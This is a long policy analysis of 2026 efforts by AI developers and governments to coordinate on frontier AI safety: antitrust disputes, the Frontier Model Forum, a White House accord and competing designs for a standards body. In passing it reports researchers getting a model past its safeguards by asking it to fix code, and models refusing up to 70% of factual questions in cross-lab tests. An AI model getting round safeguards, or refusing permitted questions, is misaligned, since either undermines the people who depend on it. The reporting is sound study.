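On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to developers, the leading companies to coordinate on safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate with each other. He thought the American government should mediate the companies' talks, or at least permit them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

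Three days later Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. New rules could keep out competitors, and the exemption would then let the established companies work together. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Another senior official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

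Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allowed companies to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. They cited an earlier federal statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats.

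The two sides were partly talking about different activities. OpenAI and the experts have a good case on testing and warnings about dangerous behaviour, which the rule of reason would probably protect. But the cybersecurity statement is about sharing information and doesn't help companies that agree to slow down product development. A waiver limited to conversations might not cover such an agreement either.

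In 2015, Congress gave companies a firmer exemption for cybersecurity by providing that sharing threat information for security purposes would not violate antitrust law. Felstead supports a similar bill, drafted by the Law Reform Institute, for the risks of frontier models. The bill would let the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. This would partly address Ferguson's concern, because companies could not use the exemption indefinitely as cover for a cartel.

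By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson was by then one of four officials leading a federal task force on AI policy, so companies seeking an exemption had to persuade one of its main critics.

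Smaller developers also objected. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Infobae's *Las empresas de IA prometieron frenar juntas* (2026) reports that Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, said that when dominant companies close off a market, small rivals can only sell themselves or disappear. Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, but the steel producers' conduct in 1980 shows that its worry is reasonable.

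### The lawsuit over slower development

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and are asking the court to declare the alleged coordination illegal and forbid it, according to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google и SpaceXAI обвинили в сговоре для замедления развития ИИ* (2026).

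The plaintiffs rely heavily on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his proposals and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported them. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

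The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to a joint decision to do so because subscribers would keep paying the same price for products that improved more slowly. Developers say that competitive pressure keeps any of them from slowing down alone. This helps the plaintiffs, who reply that antitrust law exists to protect that pressure.

But the plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Four executives who publicly support the same idea may be accepting an offer from a rival, or they may each be giving an opinion. The July statement is also ambiguous evidence, because it called on the government to support a global slowdown. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a policy, even if it would reduce competition.

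The companies were still competing on price. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less than its previous model, and OpenAI released two models at half the price of their predecessors. Infobae considers these price cuts the companies' best legal defence, but also the strongest reason to doubt their promise to slow down. The defence is only partial, because the alleged agreement was about how quickly models become more capable, and companies can cut prices while slowing research. The subscribers would have just as much trouble proving that a particular improvement would have arrived sooner without the agreement.

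The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House accord could raise related antitrust concerns, because its signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards". The president's signature on the accord protects the companies politically, but it does not exempt them from Section 1.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and send its part of the dispute to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI split off, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That decision was about who stays in the case and did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement.

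## What joint bodies have AI developers formed or planned, and what did governments do?

AI developers had a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, three years before they signed the White House accord. It publishes guidance, funds research and helps its members warn each other about dangers, but it doesn't hold them to any standard. In 2026 three of its members planned a stricter body and hoped the federal government would supervise it. The White House told them to reach agreement within the industry first.

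### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to safeguards that President Joe Biden's administration had brokered, according to Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made similar promises that September.

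The companies promised to test their systems internally and externally before selling them, and to protect model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy of a model. They also promised to share information about managing risks with governments and researchers, let outsiders report flaws, and watermark AI-generated material. Companies would face no punishment for breaking these promises, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out.

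In one of the July commitments, each company promised to set up or join a forum where developers could agree on shared safety standards. Five days after the White House announced the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They had probably been planning it while they negotiated with officials, since four rivals could hardly have designed a joint body in five days. As in aviation, the companies and the government acted so close together that it is unclear who prompted whom.

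Officials offered the Forum no money, legal powers or antitrust relief. A request may have been enough because only four large companies had to agree, and the agreement was modest.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside research and evaluations. It must also have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. Members must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

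The three-year pledge discourages companies from joining for one project and then leaving. The safety criteria are weaker than they look because they apply only at admission. A company has to show that its reviews could delay a model, but the criteria don't provide for anyone to check later whether the reviews ever do. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

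The Frontier Model Forum is small compared with INPO. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, while INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million. The Forum's board consists of six executives, one from each member company, and unlike FINRA's board, it has no public members.

The Forum mostly produces written guidance. Its staff and members work on biology, cybersecurity and "frontier AI frameworks", companies' written plans for managing the most severe risks. A framework typically describes which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Four technical reports cover how to assess a model's abilities, set risk thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors.

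The Forum's guidance includes three short papers on biology, published between December 2024 and May 2025. One sorts biological safety tests into types. Another proposes that developers publish some test results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private, because a full account of what a model can do with viruses could help someone misuse it. The third describes growing agreement among developers on how capable a model must be in biology before it may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

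Papers like these are a step towards a standard, because developers can't compare results until they classify their tests the same way. But a member that disagrees with the paper on thresholds can still release its model. The Forum doesn't write binding standards or penalise members. Of the five kinds of organisation described earlier, it most resembles a research consortium.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that the four founders and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second round in November 2025.

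One grant helped the research group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, which include original photographs and microscope images, check whether a model can give practical help when a virus experiment goes wrong. SecureBio makes the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Developers outside the Forum can therefore use the test without having helped pay for it. This is good for safety but gives them no reason to join.

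Members get more for themselves from an agreement they signed in March 2025, 20 months after the founders announced the Forum. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get a model past its safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it;
- worrying capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously in harmful ways.

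Airlines similarly learned from each other's near misses. A warning about a new attack may be worth more to a developer than the membership dues it pays. The annual report gives no figures on how many warnings members have exchanged or how they responded, so outsiders can't easily judge the agreement's value.

### Federal testing and the June 2026 order

The Biden administration also set up its own testing centre, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

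In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate AI abilities that might threaten national security, and help companies write voluntary security standards.

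Meanwhile, the administration was reducing the threat of regulation. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI in his first week back in office. In December 2025 he signed an order to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with differing state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

By the spring of 2026, however, officials wanted earlier access to new models. A draft executive order proposed letting the government review them for 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

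He signed a weaker version on 2 June without a ceremony. It cut the review period to 30 days and let companies decide whether to take part. PPC Land (2026) reports that the delay followed pushback from the industry, including David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI.

The administration then spent the summer negotiating how the reviews would work. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July it was discussing benchmarks and timelines for new models, and who could have access to them in the United States and abroad. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules.

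Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the administration didn't publish the resulting framework and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a personal blog post by Goryachev (2026), gives some of the terms. Companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, and the threshold for testing is classified. The framework also includes rules on confidentiality and security, and protects the companies' intellectual property.

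Publishing such a threshold could show an attacker which abilities worry the government most, which may be a good reason to keep it secret. But secrecy also removes much of the benefit of a common standard, because a small developer can't design its own tests to match a threshold it hasn't seen, and customers can't tell what a model has passed.

Companies were organising separately too. In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms formed an alliance on AI security, according to Goryachev.

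By October the federal testing centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Developers that want a lasting arrangement with the government have reason to wonder who will run the centre in a year.

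### How a public-private plan became a private one

In July Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by Washington and funded by developers. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. TechCentral connects their enthusiasm to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model about a month earlier, which showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. Developers hoped that a body with agreed procedures would prevent another sudden shutdown. If TechCentral is right, the shutdown did more than any of the administration's requests to push them towards a joint body, although officials may not have intended that.

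Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a standards body in private before Dario Amodei published his essay of 12 September on slowing AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay.

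The three companies first wanted an industry-led body with federal oversight. According to Stan, the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House had told the companies they needed to find industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises The Information's reporting.

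That condition may be hard to meet. If "consensus" means every major developer, any one of them can keep the government out by refusing to agree, just as one firm could hold up the shared laboratory in the example of 20 firms. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). With stockbrokers, by contrast, Congress passed the Maloney Act before they had organised.

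In late September The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define what developers' voluntary promises mean in practice. For example, a promise of external testing does not specify how much time testers will have or whether they will test the same version of the model that customers will use.

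The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI didn't have the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to do more of the testing. That would add testers, but they would be examining the products of the companies that created SAFA.

For chief executive, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. ETV Bharat reports that the companies approached both. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. The companies considered candidates from both parties, which suggests that they wanted a body that could survive a change of president.

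Experts with no ties to the companies or the testers are hard to find, and two possible scientific advisers both have such ties. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and might seek SAFA's approval as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

The reports didn't explain what SAFA could do to a developer that ignored it, so the comparison with FINRA is mostly about who pays and who writes the rules. SAFA might only be able to publish standards and approve auditors.

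In early December SAFA was still a plan, and the companies hoped to carry it out by early 2027. One aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but other coverage doesn't support that.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report on SAFA, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document called the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and around the same time Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to use it. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

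The accord commits each company to four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
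3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. But financial auditors apply common accounting standards. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore test for different dangers, hire different auditors and both pass.

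The auditors' task is also narrow. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could do well if those controls worked as intended. Outside certification under Responsible Care had a similar weakness.

The audits therefore won't mean much without common standards, which the accord leaves the companies to develop. They agreed to meet regularly to work on standards and best practices as models become more capable, but the accord didn't create an organisation to do this or set a date for the first meeting. It also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which is a much weaker warning than a bill in Congress.

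Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He also suggested appointing about ten people to watch over the work. The companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. Each joint effort since 2023 has had a different group of companies behind it:

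| Company | 2023 commitments | Frontier Model Forum | Planning SAFA | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July | Founder | Yes | Signed |
| Google | July | Founder | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | July | Founder | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | July | Founder | No | Attended only |
| Amazon | July | Joined 2024 | No | Attended only |
| Meta | July | Joined 2024 | No | Signed |
| Nvidia | September | No | No | Signed |
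| SpaceX (xAI) | No | No | No | Signed |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have taken part in all four. Meta signed the accord, and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, but this may not reflect a change of mind. Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what he had argued all along. Meta can keep the promises in the accord without letting its rivals judge whether it has done so.

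### The deadlines set in December

In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advances in AI, and its remit included standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

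On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord's main steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable, which the White House published on X. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It would also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance (White House statement, quoted in CNA, 2026).

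The officials at the meeting included Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had been suspicious of the companies' requests for antitrust relief.

These dates improve on the 2023 commitments because outsiders can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the companies' promises remain voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and publish nothing for a year.

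SAFA is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. But the six companies had 28 days from the meeting to hire their auditors, and SAFA might not open until after they had done so. It would then have to accept the auditors its founders had already chosen or tell those founders to replace them.

### Government-backed efforts in Britain

In June 2026, the British government set up an industry group, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, with BCS, a professional body for computing. AI assurance means checking that a system works as it should and giving others evidence that it does. The consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible use of it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). This aim is broader and less demanding than overseeing frontier developers.

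Britain's AI Security Institute has offered to work with those developers directly, without seeking to impose requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, proposes working out good practice with industry that could later become formal technical standards. The institute has three years' experience of testing frontier models, so it can contribute technical knowledge.

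The institute also warns that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. This is a problem for the American testing framework, which gives officials access only in the last 30 days before release. By then, a developer may have been using the model internally for months.

On 4 December King Charles III launched another set of voluntary principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon present. One principle is that developers and the companies that deploy AI should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Hassabis, who had stepped down in August from running Google's AI work, was the principles' best-known supporter in the industry. The principles aren't designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*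 (2026), but the British government wants to use its presidency of the G20 to bring together countries willing to regulate AI.

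## Could AI developers run a shared testing and standards body?

If AI developers founded a shared body, it might lack the power to delay a member's model or to examine a company that refused to join. In 2026, executives and lawyers published several designs for such a body, which differ most over who would have that power.

### Four designs

The best-known plan is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It proposes a standards body like FINRA, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. The body would choose benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

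Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory testing, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

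Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. TechCentral described the board as majority-independent, but in his essay he didn't commit to an independent majority or say who would appoint its members. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

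Google had published a similar proposal in June, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), for a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass. They would check companies against common standards only after the FARO had adopted some.

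Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, worked out many details that Google and Hassabis left open. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would require any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations to join. Members would elect the industry governors instead of getting one seat each. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups.

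Thomas relies on the board for independence because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A federal supervisor would still approve every rule. It could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Without this pressure, Thomas expects companies would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop.

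Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Qualified outsiders would have to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework at the same time. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An agency could fine them or stop them releasing further models until they corrected a violation. To prevent abuse of these powers, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and to act only on listed violations, instead of on its own judgement of the risk.

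| Design | Who chooses the people in charge | Who pays | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Not specified | Mostly industry | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first, later the body |
| Google | Not specified | Industry | Developers, with outside auditors checking their procedures | Not specified, though the body would enforce its rules |
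| Thomas | Members elect industry governors; both groups approve independents | Companies that supply computing power | The body's own staff | The body before release, the supervisor afterwards |
| Anthropic | Government runs the agency; developers engage evaluators | Developers, a pooled fund or government | Developers and independent evaluators | The agency, possibly through a court |

Google and Anthropic also disagree about publicity. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would publish their own review of a company's risk report and say whether they disagreed with it. Google's plan would let a company respond to an audit before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. INPO didn't publish its grades either, but it shared them with every chief executive in the industry and with an insurer. Google's plan doesn't include sharing audit reports with a similar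 group.

In July the White House was reviewing another plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, that would have put a FINRA-style body under the SEC. Thomas points out that the SEC knows how to supervise such bodies but can't judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Would a small group hold together?

Under Olson's condition, one of six equal companies would gain from paying for the whole body if it cost less than a sixth of its total value to the six. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer. At that rate, a staff of about 400, the size of INPO's, would cost $400 million a year, while the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue would have paid for three engineers. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split the $400 million equally, each would pay about $133 million a year, which companies that build frontier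 models could probably afford.

AI developers disagree about whether they need a common body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in September that competition and the risk of lawsuits already give each company enough reason to be careful. His main example was Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent to make it more secure (Chris Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He said that Meta also used independent evaluators and that "other labs can just do this too".

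Lawsuits can be expensive. Weeks earlier, Meta had agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle states' claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. But a settlement comes after the alleged harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. Customers can stop using a model that often makes mistakes, but they have little way of knowing whether it might help someone carry out a biological attack. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore stronger for common, visible failures than for the rare ones that a safety body would mostly exist to prevent.

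Meta may also have a legal reason to stay out of a shared body. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, noted that Zuckerberg's case for competition matched the argument of the subscribers suing four of Meta's rivals.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a similar view to Zuckerberg's, calling safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, according to ETV Bharat. The two men's public opposition helped stall the White House's plan for a public-private body, as Li Jia reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. A small group of companies is easier to organise, but each large member has more power to block the effort.

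The three companies planning SAFA can start without Meta. According to Li, they didn't expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Meta could still ignore the standards then.

### How AI compares with earlier industries

One AI developer's safety problem can bring government pressure on the others. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked it to read some code and fix the flaws. The Commerce Department then put Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 under export controls, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide for two weeks. The government soon put pressure on OpenAI as well. Nuclear utilities had a similar fear that one bad plant could close the rest. But customers who lose access to one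 AI model can often switch to a rival's, so other developers may gain sales from a shutdown. This makes their shared interest in safety weaker than the utilities' was, at least until an accident frightens the government into restricting every developer.

**Benefits for members.** Hassabis thinks that companies will want the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab". That might appeal to a newcomer, but Meta and OpenAI are already prominent and hardly need it. A predictable review would be worth more to them after the events of June. But TechCentral points out that the government would keep its power over exports, so it could still shut down a model that had passed. Thomas suggests the firmer incentive of making compliance a condition of selling to the federal government. Developers with few federal customers would have less reason to care.

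**Seats and dues.** The Cotton-Textile Institute divided its posts between North and South from the start. SAFA's three founders have been discussing its leaders and functions before other developers join, so a later member would inherit its rivals' choices. Elected seats, as in Thomas's design, would help prevent any one company from steering the rules. His design would also collect dues from companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Developers could then not threaten to withhold dues, and even the use of foreign models on American computers would help fund the body.

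**Neutral staff.** Experts without ties to developers are scarce. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the federal testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after about three months. A private body that paid well might keep people longer. Thomas would let members lend staff to the committees that draft rules, but would have the body's own employees examine the companies. INPO borrows inspectors from other utilities, but an engineer on loan from OpenAI who examined an unreleased Google model would return to OpenAI knowing what that model did well.

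**Secrets.** Evaluators need to see a lot to judge a model. In September Amodei promised them permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Google's plan would instead give auditors a fixed set of documents, which protects trade secrets but leaves auditors unable to follow up on anything the documents omit. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, a danger FINRA never faced. They want rules for classified findings in place before any arise.

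Hassabis suggested that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Members would have to give up something close to output, which the cotton mills refused to do. A developer that kept working during a slowdown would gain the most, so members would need a reliable way to check on each other. Coordinating a slowdown would also carry more antitrust risk than anything else the body did. A body that only tests models and writes standards has a better chance of keeping its members, though some supporters consider a slowdown the main reason to have one.

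**A government that will act.** The US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026, so developers have reason to take it seriously. But its threats are hard to interpret. Trump played down the danger of AI in September, and Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI until June, had promised that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Nuclear utilities knew that the NRC could close a reactor and roughly what would lead it to do so. AI developers have seen the government act suddenly and then negotiate, so they have little idea what would happen if they ignored their own standards body.

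### Models that stay outside

An open-weight model is harder to control than one that customers reach through its developer's servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy, and users can retrain their copies to weaken the safeguards. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to find dangers while the developer can still withhold the model. The test also has to be more demanding, because the examiner must consider what the model could do without its safeguards.

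Hassabis would apply the same rules to open and closed models and give open-source developers a voice on the board. Thomas would instead regulate the companies that offer open-weight models to American customers. These companies could use only models that had passed testing and were listed on a register, and would have to declare that they hadn't weakened the safeguards. A federal supervisor would keep the register and pay for the tests, so that companies didn't repeat each other's work. These rules would be much harder for a cloud provider with offices in the United States to ignore than for someone who downloaded the weights at home.

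Chinese developers make this more than a technical difficulty. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly equalled the best American models, according to Kahn. Another developer, Zhipu, publishes its models openly, and its founder argues that broad access makes people safer than technological barriers do. An American body can't ask these companies to contribute much. Thomas would give them no vote, because their staff couldn't get the security clearances needed for some tests and Congress wouldn't let a Chinese company help write American rules.

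The body would influence foreign developers mainly through access to American customers. If the law required every model sold in the United States to pass the body's tests, a Chinese company that wanted to sell there would have to submit its models. Other countries might also rely on the results, as many drug regulators rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. Neither pressure would affect a model that a government built for its own military. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says foreign companies have no clear reason to take part while testing remains voluntary.

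Foreign competition also affects American members. Huang and Trump warn that restraint will help China. A 30-day review by itself delays each release by at most a month, and by less if the developer submits the model while still finishing other work. An open-ended slowdown would delay developers far more and be harder to defend while Chinese rivals carried on.

American allies may also be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies pay for. Nguyen and colleagues expect this of officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo, and would reserve seats on the body for allied governments. Google prefers reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and the others accept the result. Altman proposed an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). China has called for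 a global organisation open to every country.

Reciprocity requires the least from governments, because none has to submit its companies to a foreign inspector. But it works only if each government trusts the others' tests. Britain and the United States already have testing centres that could compare methods. Trust between the United States and China would be much harder to build, and countries that use frontier models without making any would have little to offer in exchange. TechCentral, a South African outlet, notes that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no say in which models reach their markets.

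### Are the tests good enough to standardise?

Nguyen and colleagues, who include former chief AI officials of the National Security Agency and NIST, think that there is no settled science of frontier testing yet. Models soon reach the top score on many tests. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a model after it has passed. The four safety tests described earlier ranked the same twelve models in almost unrelated orders, which supports the group's view.

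Rival AI developers can evidently publish test results unfavorable to themselves, at least about products already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to help with harmful requests. But it reported that o3, another OpenAI model, behaved as well as Claude or better overall.

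The exercise also produced a disagreement that a standards committee would have to settle. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but made more mistakes. Which models did better depends on how many refusals one will accept to avoid a wrong answer. A developer whose models rarely refuse would prefer a scoring rule that penalises refusals. As with the choice between steel and plastic tubing, the committee members would work for the companies whose products the standard affects.

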